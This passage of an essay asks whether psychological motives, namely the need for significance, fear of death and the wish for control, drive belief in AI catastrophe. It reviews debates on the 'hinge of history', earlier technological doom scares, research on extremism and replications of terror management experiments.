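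Mogensen's mathematics is correct, but almost all of that 10% comes from the case in which everyone dies, where this century counts as the most influential because no later centuries rival it. Ranking first for that reason doesn't show that anyone alive could have prevented the extinction. A sceptic about AI would also not grant the 10%. In a correction to the 2019 post, MacAskill says he means to assess the combined claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future follows it.

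Another reply is that early centuries deserve a higher prior than late ones. If every century has a 2% chance of an event that permanently settles the future, such as extinction or a lasting world dictatorship, the chance for this century is 2%, however many centuries might have followed. Evidence that is 50 times more likely to appear in such a century than in others would raise that chance to about 50%. MacAskill accepts that earlier centuries are more likely to have people in them, but treats this as a reason to discount the future rather than as part of a century's influence. He rejects a prior proposed by Ord that favours early people, partly because it would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago.

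The 2% chance of extinction per century can't have applied throughout human history, however. Our species is about 3,000 centuries old, and at that rate it would almost certainly have died out long ago. The figure is plausible only if the danger is new. According to Mogensen, Ord argues that it is, because human-made risks to our survival first exceeded natural ones when nuclear weapons arrived.

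Economic growth is also unusually fast now, and it can't stay this fast for long on a historical scale. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce ten billion billion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument on the other side, because a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to come across the technology that decides its fate. But the next few centuries might also have fast growth and weapons that could kill everyone. These replies make it much more plausible that the hinge falls in the next few thousand years, but they give little reason to single out this century.

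MacAskill also argues from the trend that later generations are better placed to use money well. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, saw slavery as natural and had no idea how long humanity might last. If that person had money to give away, we would want them to leave it to us. Since our knowledge and values are still improving, people in 2400 will presumably wish that we had left ours to them. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares the past with today and says little about whether influence rose from one earlier period to the next. If anything, MacAskill shows that we are the most influential people so far, a claim that should have started with a low prior by his own reasoning. His argument also works only if somebody survives to inherit the money, which people who fear AI catastrophe doubt.

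Worrying about AI doesn't require settling this debate. A 10% chance of extinction this century would be worth reducing even if some later century faced a 20% chance. MacAskill himself thinks it plausible that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge justifies spending a lot on what would matter most if we do. The flattering part of the hinge claim is the further idea that nobody else will ever matter as much. An easy way to test the purpose hypothesis would be to ask people who work on AI risk how they would feel about leaving the decisive work to their great-grandchildren.

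### The record of technological doom

The factor of 50 depends on how often people in ordinary centuries have had evidence that looked as convincing as ours, so the record of earlier scares matters. Landau-Taylor argues that Western society has believed itself on the brink of technological apocalypse ever since the First World War, and that only the technology changes. In the 1920s and 1930s people feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation. After 1950 they feared that fallout would make the whole Earth lethal, and in the 1980s that soot from burning cities would block the sun. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine from overpopulation in 1968, and *The Limits to Growth* added exhausted resources and pollution in 1972. The next fear was global warming, which some activists and journalists said would make the planet uninhabitable, and the latest is AI. He says that when one mechanism failed,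 another took its place, because the demand for apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

The list is strong evidence against people who were confident of doom, but hardly any evidence against those who put the risk at 10%. It contains six scares, excluding global warming and AI, which aren't over. If each had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and they were independent, the chance of civilisation surviving all six was 53%. At 50% each, it was under 2%. Landau-Taylor doesn't distinguish confident pessimists from moderate ones. He selects fears for their popularity, and most of the people he quotes gave no probability.

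Landau-Taylor's cases also differ widely in kind. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation but right that bombers would destroy cities. By Landau-Taylor's reckoning, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, a share similar to that of the Thirty Years' War, and tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Predictions about the effects of a full-scale nuclear war are still untested, although he argues that smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 and from Canadian wildfires in 2017 was less dangerous than models of nuclear winter implied. He treats smog, acid rain and ozone-damaging chemicals as problems that industry proved able to solve, but he also says that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory. In those cases the alarm may be part of why the disaster didn't happen. A list like his could also never include a correct prediction of human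 extinction, because nobody would be left to write it.

Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, only a small debate among intellectuals about coal running out. The fear spread suddenly with the First World War and its machine guns and mass-produced shells. The purpose hypothesis doesn't easily explain this timing, since people presumably wanted to matter in 1880 too. Landau-Taylor thinks the war destroyed a faith in steady progress. That may be true, but the war also gave people good reason to fear the next one. Evan Zimmerman, also writing in Palladium, traces the fear of runaway inventions back to Icarus and the golem, and cites Thomas Carlyle on the panics that came with industry in 1829. But these stories, such as the golem threatening Prague, are mostly about losing control rather than the end of the world.

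In the calculation, a factor of 50 means that evidence as strong as ours would turn up in about one ordinary century out of fifty. If it would turn up in one out of five, the factor falls to 5, and a 1% prior rises only to about 5%. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether the dread of bombers in 1932 was as well founded as the fear of AI is now, which we can't determine by counting failed predictions. Landau-Taylor accepts this, saying that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate apart from the broader trend.

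## Does the need to matter draw people to extreme causes?

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues theorize that people go to extremes because they want to matter. Their theory is probably the closest psychology comes to a general version of the purpose hypothesis. They developed it mainly to explain terrorism, and most of the evidence concerns people who committed violence or approved of it. Nearly everyone who worries about AI is peaceful, so any comparison applies only to their motives. But Kruglanski intends the theory to cover peaceful devotion too.

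### From insignificance to commitment

Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, define the need for significance as a desire for social worth, or mattering to the people whose good opinion one wants. They think everyone has this need, though it is much stronger in some people than in others. It differs from self-esteem, since a suffragette could think very well of herself while most of society held her in contempt.

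Even ambitious people don't pursue significance all the time, so something has to arouse the need. A person may lose significance through failure, rejection or humiliation. He may expect to lose it unless he acts, for example if he would be ashamed not to volunteer for a dangerous mission. Or he may see a chance to gain it by doing something heroic or impressing an audience. Once aroused, the need becomes a quest for significance, an active search for a way to matter. If the quest is strong enough, it overrides the wish for safety, comfort and family life, which normally stops people from doing anything drastic.

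People who need to matter learn what to do from a narrative, a shared story about which acts deserve respect. Some communities admire courage in battle, while others admire wealth, good exam results or kindness to strangers. A network of friends or comrades then confirms the narrative by honouring those who live up to it. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Making of Violent Extremists* that in terrorism, the narrative supplies a collective cause and justifies violence on its behalf, and the network makes that justification seem morally acceptable. Psychologists call this combination of need, narrative and network the 3N model.

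Ines, the invented software tester, fits the model well. Her pointless job left her need unmet, a friend introduced her to a network, and the calculation that credited her with saving 40,000 lives was her narrative. Her need explains why she was looking for something, but not why she found AI risk. If her friend had belonged to a mountain rescue team, Ines might have joined it instead and never thought about AI.

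Kruglanski and colleagues define significance so broadly that it is hard to think of a motive that wouldn't fit. They treat competence, independence and belonging as ways of achieving significance or as evidence of having it. Researchers can test the theory only by choosing a narrower measure, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

### Offenders who turned violent

In *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016) studied 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States, mostly on the far left, on the far right or in Islamist movements. Their database draws on court records, newspapers and other published sources. In 62% of cases the crime or plot was violent, such as murder or armed robbery. The other cases involved acts such as laundering money or evading taxes for the cause. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had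 lost significance were more likely to be in the violent group.

The researchers had no direct measure of how significant the offenders felt, so they used the offenders' circumstances as a proxy. They combined unemployment, an irregular work history and low social class into a score for economic loss. People with the highest possible score had 4.3 times the odds of violence of people with the lowest. For an offender with no relationship troubles, that would raise the chance of violence from just under half to about 80%. Trouble with both romantic relationships and friendships multiplied the odds by about 2.5. After the researchers allowed for age, education, criminal record, radical friends and several other factors, the figures were 2.8 for economic loss and 3.5 for relationship trouble.

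Violence was also linked to who the offenders' friends were. The odds of violence were less than half as high for offenders whose friends were lawful activists or nonviolent lawbreakers as for those with violent friends. But offenders with no radical friends were about as likely to be violent as those with violent friends. The researchers suggest that isolation may make people feel even less significant.

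The data lacked employment status for 57% of the offenders and information about romantic troubles for 76%. The researchers created 25 versions of the dataset with plausible values in the gaps and pooled the results. They found the same pattern when they counted every gap as an absence of trouble. Journalists probably look much harder for failed relationships in the life of a murderer than in the life of a tax evader, and neither method would correct for that.

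Another, simpler explanation for the economic result is that people without a good job have less to lose by going to prison. The paper opens with the *Communist Manifesto*'s line that workers have nothing to lose but their chains. The researchers consider whether hardship just makes people less willing to obey social norms, but they think this unlikely because most of the violence was not impulsive and required personal sacrifice. That is a fair reply about impulsiveness, but people with little to lose can also plan carefully.

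The study cannot show who joins an extreme cause, because everyone in it had already joined one and it has no comparison group of ordinary people. The offenders weren't obviously failures. Of those with known circumstances, only 12% were unemployed and 65% were middle class. The results concern how far committed people will go. An equivalent study of AI risk would compare activists who block the doors of an AI company with those who write reports, and it wouldn't explain why either group fears AI.

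### How the group changes the effect

Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019), in *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*, tested whether the need to matter affects people differently in different social settings. They ran four surveys with a total of 1,308 people in Sri Lanka, Morocco and Indonesia, and in each country compared a more radical setting with a less radical one. They measured the quest for individual significance by asking people whether they had feelings such as worthlessness or shame, and the quest for collective significance by asking whether their group got the respect it deserved.

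The table shows how strongly each quest correlated with support for violence in three of the surveys. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Group | Collective quest | Individual quest |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan Tamils who never joined the Tamil Tigers | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Former Tamil Tigers | 0.18 | 0.18 |
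| Residents of Casablanca | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Residents of Tetouan, a recruiting ground for jihadists | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Indonesian moderates | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Indonesian Islamists who reject violence | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Indonesian jihadists | 0.70 | −0.28 |

In each country, the collective quest was more closely linked to support for violence in the more radical setting, which is good evidence that the network matters. But the purpose hypothesis is mostly about wanting to matter as an individual, and the individual quest shows the opposite pattern. Among the jihadists, people who felt worthless supported violence less than the others did.

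One possible reason is that the keenest jihadists had already found the significance they were looking for. On average, the jihadists reported feeling insignificant less often than the moderates. Another, suggested by Jasko and colleagues, is that radical groups teach members to see personal humiliations as part of a wrong done to everyone like them. If either explanation is right, a survey of current members reveals little about what they felt before they joined.

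The high correlations for the collective quest may come partly from overlap between the questions. In Sri Lanka, one item was "I will never be satisfied until Tamils get the recognition they deserve", and another was that the world would be much better if Tamils had a major say in it. The researchers then asked whether Tamils could progress only after getting a separate state. A committed Tamil nationalist would probably agree with all three, even without a great need to feel significant. In Tetouan, where the questions were about Muslims and Islam, the collective quest correlated at 0.81 with ideological extremism, which is about what one would expect from two questionnaires on the same subject.

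The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose a psychologist asks people whether AI safety gets the recognition it deserves, treats the answers as a measure of the quest for significance, and finds that they predict p(doom). The answers would predict it anyway, because anyone who expects extinction will want people to take the subject more seriously. It would be better to ask people how much they want to be important, without mentioning AI.

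### Experiments on self-sacrifice

*The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice*, by Dugas, Bélanger and colleagues, reports six studies of people's willingness to sacrifice themselves for a cause. In the first, a correlational study, people who had lost significance were more willing. That correlation can't show that the loss caused the willingness, but in later experiments, experiences that reflected badly on people's worth increased it, even after the researchers controlled for good and bad moods. Failure at something important had a larger effect than failure at something trivial. In another study, the search for significance statistically explained the link between loss and willingness to sacrifice. Self-sacrifice also made people feel more significant than pleasurable experiences did.

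These experiments are the best evidence that the need to matter can cause commitment. The control for mood is important because failure could have had the same effect just by making people miserable and reckless. Still, saying you would make a sacrifice is much easier than making one. Other theories of sacrifice put more weight on feeling at one with the group, or on values that people refuse to trade for money. Someone can also become more willing to suffer for a cause without changing her factual beliefs. For example, Ines might volunteer for unpaid weekend work after a humiliating review and still put p(doom) at 8%.

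### Two meta-analyses

*Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 42 studies of Kruglanski's theory to estimate average effects. It found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and network, and weakly with the need for significance. All four associations were statistically significant.

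Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, seem to contradict the idea that the need to matter draws people to extreme causes. They combined 248 correlations from 30,082 people, covering needs for belonging, self-esteem, respect and self-actualization, a category that includes meaning and certainty. They found no detectable overall relationship between these needs and extremism, with a correlation of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.08).

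However, the average combines two kinds of measure that should correlate with extremism in opposite directions. A lonely man who badly wants respect and is drawn to an extreme group would score low on a questionnaire about how well his needs are satisfied, but high on one about how much he desires respect. If many people are like him, extremism will have a negative correlation with satisfaction and a positive one with desire, and the two will cancel out in the average. When Wood and Hales separated the measures, they found a correlation of −0.09 for satisfaction, based on 178 results, and 0.21 for desire, based on 70. The overall figure of 0.02 is therefore not evidence against the theory.

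Both effects are small, though. If desire and extremism each followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that about 57% of people with an above-average desire were also above average in extremism, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Among people with below-average satisfaction, the figure would be about 53%. Wood and Hales warn that the vast majority of people with strong needs will never become extremists.

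The results of the two meta-analyses are more similar than their headlines suggest. In both, wanting significance or something like it predicts extremism better than lacking it does, though Da Silva and colleagues found a strong association with wanting it and Wood and Hales found a modest one. Wood and Hales may have diluted the association by including needs that have little to do with significance. But if studies in Da Silva's analysis used questions like those about Tamil recognition, part of the strong association comes from asking about nearly the same thing twice. Da Silva and colleagues found that their results depended on how researchers measured or manipulated the variables, but not on whom they sampled, which is consistent with this suspicion.

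A systematic review, *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, covers 84 studies. Of these, 74 had results that supported the theory's predictions and 29 had results that contradicted them, with some studies having both. The evidence that losing significance leads to extremism was inconsistent, but there was more consistent evidence that people who have lost significance tend to belong to radical networks. The finding about networks is more relevant to who joins, although belonging to a radical network might also cause people to lose standing.

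Of the needs Wood and Hales studied, the need for reputation is closest to Kruglanski's idea of significance. Its overall correlation with extremism was 0.08, which could easily be chance, but people who wanted more respect and people who felt they had too little both tended to be more extreme. For animal rights and environmentalism, probably the causes in the study most similar to AI safety, the correlation was −0.02, but this figure again mixes satisfaction with desire, so it could hide a real effect. Only two of the 248 results measured what people did, both by counting how many people extremists had killed. The rest measured attitudes, intentions and support.

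People drawn to extreme causes may want company more than importance. In a 2025 survey, Waterschoot and Roets divided insignificance into frustrated needs for autonomy, competence and close relationships. The lack of close relationships was a prominent predictor of violent extremist attitudes, while the other two added fairly little. If the same is true of AI-risk groups, some recruits may join because they're lonely, and would have been just as happy in another social group.

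### Peaceful commitment

There is less evidence about peaceful causes. In a 2008 study by Simon and others, which Jasko and colleagues cite in their work on offenders, people who identified strongly with a peace movement gave it more money when they were unsure whether it accepted them. This looks like a response to a threatened loss of significance. A volunteer waiting to hear whether an AI-safety group will hire her might work harder for the same reason. Outright rejection may have a different effect. Offenders who had lost their place in a group were, if anything, slightly less violent than others, perhaps because they had lost touch with the people and ideas that encouraged violence. But this result was not statistically significant, and the information was missing for 86% of the sample.

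Jasko and colleagues also cite a review which found that suffering can make people more willing to help others, including strangers, partly because helping restores a sense of meaning. *Living on the Edge*, an article from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, goes further and argues that the same search for significance drives both terrorists and Nobel laureates. That may well be true, and if so, knowing that someone has this motive tells us very little about whether her cause is good.

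### What the theory implies about AI-risk groups

Suppose two people know the same facts about AI and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One has just failed to get a research job she had wanted for years, and the other is content with his life. If Kruglanski is right, she is more likely than he is to join an AI-risk group, provided she knows people who admire that kind of work. If her friends admired entrepreneurs instead, the same disappointment might lead her to start a company, perhaps one that builds AI.

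A person doesn't have to be unhappy to be recruited, since the chance to gain significance can also arouse the quest for it. The heroic role in AI-risk culture offers that chance, and it could appeal to a successful student as much as to someone with a dull job. A study that found AI-risk workers had happy childhoods and good careers would therefore not refute the theory. However, researchers have studied the loss of significance much more than opportunities to gain it.

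Joining an extreme cause should make people feel less insignificant, at least for a while. A psychologist who surveyed established members might therefore find that they feel no more need to matter than anyone else, even if that need led most of them to join.

These studies concern extreme action, mostly violent, and people's willingness to support it or make sacrifices for it. None measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The closest they came to measuring a factual belief was the claim that Tamils could progress only with their own state, which is not really a forecast. The research therefore supports the view that a need to matter affects how much people give to a cause and, more weakly, whether they join. It provides no direct evidence that this need raises anyone's p(doom).

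Extending the theory to p(doom) requires knowing what earns respect in the group. A newcomer who wants that respect has a motive to raise her estimate if members admire whoever raises the loudest alarm, but a motive to be careful if they admire accurate forecasts and public admissions of error. If Ines's colleagues had thought more highly of people who changed their minds, she might have lowered her estimate to 2% in her fourth year and been proud of it.

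## Does fear of death make the end of the world attractive?

Kruglanski treats the need to matter as basic, but terror management theory, which is older and better known, traces it to the knowledge that we will die. The social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in 1986 from Ernest Becker's ideas. The Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory* explains that people share other animals' drive to stay alive but are clever enough to see that death is inevitable and could come at any time. This knowledge could be paralysing, so people hold on to beliefs that make death seem less final.

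Some beliefs promise literal immortality, usually through a soul that survives the body. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) argue that this promise is a major reason religion has lasted. Symbolic immortality means that something of a person lives on in children, books, a nation or a cause. Scott (2019), in *Awareness and Athanasia*, describes one form as merging with a culture that will outlast one's body. People learn from their culture's worldview what makes a life valuable, and they gain self-esteem by living up to that standard. Pyszczynski, Solomon and colleagues, in *Why do people need self-esteem*, argue that this self-esteem protects people from anxiety about death. The protection lasts only as long as they believe in the worldview, so a reminder of death should make them defend it.

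According to the terror management version of the purpose hypothesis, someone who doesn't believe in a soul has to rely on a legacy to outlast death, and saving humanity from AI would be about the largest legacy anyone could leave. Hart (2019), in a handbook on the theory, notes that critics still dispute its central claim that people hold worldviews and seek self-esteem as a defence against death anxiety. People may also want a legacy for other reasons, such as love for their children.

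### A reminder of death in the laboratory

Researchers test the theory by reminding people that they will die, a technique called mortality salience. Suppose Ines took part in such an experiment as a student. The researcher asked her to describe how the thought of her own death made her feel, and to write what she thought would happen to her body as she died and afterwards. Other students, chosen at random, answered similar questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but rarely life-threatening.

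Ines then reads a dull article about a renovated hotel and answers four questions on it. The article provides a delay, because many researchers believe that people push thoughts of death away at first and that the thoughts come back a few minutes later. Finally, she fills in the missing letters in some words, such as COFF_ _, which could be "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L, which could be "skill" or "skull". If the students who wrote about death choose words like "coffin" and "skull" more often than the other students, the reminder of death has worked.

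The word task shows only that people have death on their minds. Researchers use a different measure to find out whether people defend their worldview. In a classic 1994 study, Greenberg and others had Americans read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death preferred the author of the patriotic essay more strongly than the control group did.

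### Does the effect replicate?

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated the 1994 study in 21 American laboratories with 2,220 people and could not reproduce the result. According to a post about the project by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), a random half of the laboratories designed their own version, while the others followed a procedure based on advice from several of the original authors. Neither half found the effect. At least one original author had said beforehand that they would not run the study then, because data collection, from September 2016 to May 2017, coincided with Donald Trump's election and its aftermath. This worry was reasonable because the study measures patriotism.

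Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, the last of them a founder of the theory, objected that the project had departed from its published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they included only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect.

In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then reanalysed the data under 45 sets of rules about which participants to include. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data are ten times as likely if death reminders do nothing as if they have the same positive effect in every laboratory. The table gives four of their results, with effects measured roughly in standard deviations.

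| Rules for including people | People | Labs | Effect (95% interval) | Factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, broadest | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Chatard and colleagues, broadest | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
| Chatard and colleagues, strictest | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.8 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, broadest | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |

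The strictest rules keep only white, American-born people who identify strongly with the United States, the group in which the original authors expected the clearest effect. The estimate is larger for this group, but it rests on about a tenth of the data and could easily be due to chance. Of the 45 analyses, 43 favoured no effect, and the other two favoured an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. The dispute over exclusions was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't make the evidence for the effect convincing.

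Other replication attempts have had similar results. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two failures to find the usual effect on patriotism, one among 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and the other among 784 Americans online. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled their own failed replications and found an average effect that did not differ significantly from zero, though they couldn't rule out that recruiting people online explained this result.

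Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more success with the first step. They tested 3,447 students through 22 laboratories in 11 countries, using the prompts and the hotel article that Ines met. The reminder had a small effect. Students who wrote about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words than the dental-pain group (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six students. They collected the data during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the control group may also have been thinking about death.

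Students who read about the hotel first produced on average 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the task, although many researchers expected the delay to increase the number. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary, describes this as a contradiction in the theory's evidence, because researchers often find that people defend their worldview only after a delay. If thoughts of death are already fading by then, it is hard to see how they cause the defence.

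Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) published the latest assessment of the whole literature, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, which covers between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method. They concluded that some of the effects are real but that many individual results may be spurious. They estimate that an exact repeat of a typical successful study would succeed only 19% to 25% of the time. They recommend 200 people in each group, while the average study had about 28. They advise replicators to expect a correlation of 0.18, at which about 64% of people reminded of death would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the reminders had no effect. Many Labs 4's published estimate corresponds to about 53%.

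Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), by a critic who writes on the statistics of replication, is much harsher. He had posted his own analysis of the team's data before they added a similar one to their paper. He argues that nearly all the significant results could be flukes after correcting for the tendency to publish only successes. Fifteen results are too strong to be chance, but he notes that errors or fraud can also produce such results. Chen and colleagues expect replications with 200 people per group to succeed more often, but he calculates that most would still fail.

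I think his conclusion about the published experiments is closer to the truth, because the large replications didn't depend on what journals chose to publish. They undermine the main evidence for the theory, but they don't show that fear of death has no influence on what people believe. Writing about death for a few minutes is a weak test of how a lifetime of knowing about it affects people.

### Experiments on the end of the world

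A few studies apply the theory to apocalyptic belief. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues ran five studies. They gave people an article predicting the end of humanity and measured how much the readers resisted the prediction. Those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted it less, presumably because they expected to survive the end in another form.

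The later studies in Levesque (2016), *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, tested other explanations. In the second, with 81 people, soul believers and non-believers were about equally willing to accept an unrelated scientific article, so the believers weren't simply more trusting. In the third, with 80 people, soul believers accepted the end-of-the-world article less if they had first been led to think about symbolic immortality, such as their legacy. In the fourth, with 144 people, soul believers who had thought about their legacy also accepted the article less than those who had written about death or dental pain. The fifth, with 74 people, moved the end of the world to between 50 and 200 years away, so that readers' children and grandchildren would not die in it. The pattern remained, which suggests that people weren't just worried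 about their families.

These samples are small, especially once divided by belief in a soul, and small studies in this literature have replicated badly. The researchers also couldn't assign people a belief in the soul, and believers may accept an article about the end of the world more readily because their religion already predicts it. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), a report on a survey of such beliefs, notes that how people think about the end depends on what they expect to follow it.

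Even so, the experiments on legacy fit poorly with the purpose hypothesis. Having people think about their lasting mark on the world made them less willing to believe that it would end. The studies didn't test whether this changes when people can help prevent the end, as they could in the heroic role.

Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance (2018), in *Death and end times*, tested how a reminder of death affects belief in religious prophecies of the apocalypse. The reminder strengthened this belief in people who scored high on religious fundamentalism and weakened it in those who scored low. People seem to have been defending the worldview they already had. If the same happened with AI, a reminder of death would raise the p(doom) of committed believers and lower that of sceptics, but this effect wouldn't explain how anyone became a believer.

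The experiment that comes closest to testing the purpose hypothesis manipulated meaning rather than thoughts of death. *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, a conference poster by Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, describes a study of 141 students in which the researchers threatened some students' sense of meaning and strengthened that of the others. The students then read an apocalyptic article and rated statements such as one that a world-ending event in their lifetime was a realistic possibility. Threatened students believed in the apocalypse more than the others did, but only if they had felt little meaning in their lives to begin with. This fits the idea that people who lack purpose find doom attractive, but without a neutral group we can't tell whether the threat raised belief or the boost lowered it. In a second study, of 206 students, the researchers predicted that a threat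 to meaning would make cynical students keener on preparing for the collapse of society, but it didn't. They call for a larger, preregistered study.

### What extinction would take away

In *Death and the Afterlife*, based on his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to think that even people who aren't afraid of dying would find the end of the world unattractive. By "afterlife" he means the ordinary lives of other people after we are dead, as the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains.

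He asks us to imagine living out our natural lives, knowing that everyone else will die thirty days after we do. His second case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one dies early but humanity has become infertile, so the people now alive will be the last. The London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* reports his prediction that we would feel "profound dismay" in either case and that much of our lives would lose its meaning.

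There is little point in starting a century-long search for a cancer cure if there will be no patients left to treat. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists other activities that Scheffler thinks would suffer, including political reform, protecting the environment and having children. More controversially, he suggests that art, philosophy and even food and sex might matter less to us. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) draws the lesson that we are less egoistic than we think, because we value our own lives as part of something larger.

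Terror management theorists could reply that this dismay is just the fear of death again, since the end of humanity would destroy our symbolic immortality. But Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* argues that the dismay is understandable whatever we feel about our own deaths. A woman who has accepted her own death could still be horrified that there will be no more music. Scheffler is only predicting how people would react, and some philosophers doubt the prediction. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might largely survive in both cases.

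If Scheffler is even partly right, people who gain a sense of importance from believing in AI catastrophe also lose a lot by believing in it. Ines may hope that people will remember her for helping to save humanity, but they can do so only if humanity survives. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% has to accept that there will probably be nobody left to remember anything. Scheffler's argument also helps to explain Brennan's example of a person whose belief in AI doom came first and made ordinary careers seem pointless.

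### Two predictions about p(doom)

Under terror management theory, fear of death could make people either more or less inclined to believe in AI catastrophe. A chance to save humanity offers symbolic immortality, but extinction would eliminate it. The theory doesn't specify which effect is stronger, so it can't predict whether fear of death raises or lowers p(doom), or explain why one person's estimate is 10% and another's is 95%.

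Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by asking for two probabilities instead of one. They could ask people who have no settled view on AI how likely catastrophe is if nobody works to prevent it, and how likely it is if people like them do. Without a reminder of death, Ines might have said 12% and 8%. If the reminder makes people want to be heroes, it should widen the gap, perhaps to 15% and 7%, because a hero needs a serious danger that she can reduce. If it makes them protect their legacy by denying the danger, both figures should fall, perhaps to 9% and 6%. The second effect should be strongest in people who don't believe in a soul, since they have no other kind of immortality.

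Going by Chen and colleagues' advice, such an experiment would need at least 200 people in each group, and more to compare believers in a soul with non-believers. If the gap widened, researchers would still need a second experiment to show that the thought of death was the cause, because a reminder of death also reminds people how little control they have, which may be a motive in its own right. If neither figure changed, the purpose hypothesis could still be true, since the reminder may have been too weak to affect anyone.

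## Is a hostile machine easier to accept than chance?

A lack of control alone may change what people believe, even when they aren't thinking about death. This is the main idea of compensatory control theory, developed by the social psychologist Aaron Kay and several colleagues. People dislike the thought that events are random. They can usually ignore it while they feel in charge of their own lives, but when that feeling weakens they look for something else that is in charge. In *God and the government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) used this to explain part of the strong support for religions and governments. Other psychologists later proposed that powerful enemies can serve the same purpose.

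Applied to AI, the theory suggests that some people believe in a scheming machine because a planned disaster is easier to bear than a random one. This motive differs from wanting to matter, since someone can blame an enemy for her troubles without being a hero. But both are reasons to find the idea of catastrophe appealing, regardless of how likely it is.

### Control, order and calm

The theory has three steps. Something lowers a person's sense of control, she comes to see more order in the world, and this calms her. Suppose that when Ines still tested billing software, her employer announced job cuts without saying who would be laid off. She might become convinced that a rival manager was plotting against her, and sleep better because she had an explanation. If she slept worse, the third step would have failed, even though losing control had changed her beliefs.

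In the best-known experiment on the second step, Kay and colleagues asked people to describe a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none, then asked how plausible it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, was at least partly in control of events in the universe. People who had described an uncontrollable event found this more plausible. The type of event made no difference when the question presented God as a creator instead of a controller, which suggests that people wanted someone in charge, not just a comforting belief.

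In *For God (or) country* (2010), Kay, Shepherd and colleagues found that God and government can substitute for each other. When events such as electoral instability lowered people's faith in government, their faith in God rose. In *On the belief in God* (2008), Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch had 47 people imagine something that made them anxious. Those who felt more anxious believed more strongly in a controlling God, but only if the researchers had also lowered their sense of control.

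### The comfort of an enemy

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010), in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, drew on Ernest Becker's work to extend the idea to enemies. A person can identify an enemy, work out what he wants and perhaps defeat him, but can't do any of this with bad luck. In their first study, they reminded participants of hazards beyond their control. Those who generally felt little control over their lives responded by attributing more influence to a personal enemy.

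The second study took place during the 2008 American presidential campaign. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes how researchers asked half of a group of Kansas students whether they had control over things like catching a disease or finding work in a bad economy. The other half answered questions about trivial matters, such as how much television they watched. The students who had thought about disease and jobs believed more strongly than the others did that their candidate's opponents were tampering with voting machines.

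In another study, students read that the government either could or could not cope with the recession and crime. They then chose whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of various events in their own lives. Those who read that the government could not cope blamed an enemy for bad events more often. Sullivan told Pacific Standard that people who saw society as orderly were more likely to respond to a loss of control by putting more faith in the government.

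Only the fourth study tested whether an enemy makes people calmer. After a threat to their control, people who thought about an enemy of uncertain power saw less risk in the outside world and felt more in control. If fear of AI works the same way, someone who comes to believe in a scheming machine should worry less about pandemics and about losing her job.

### Patterns in noise

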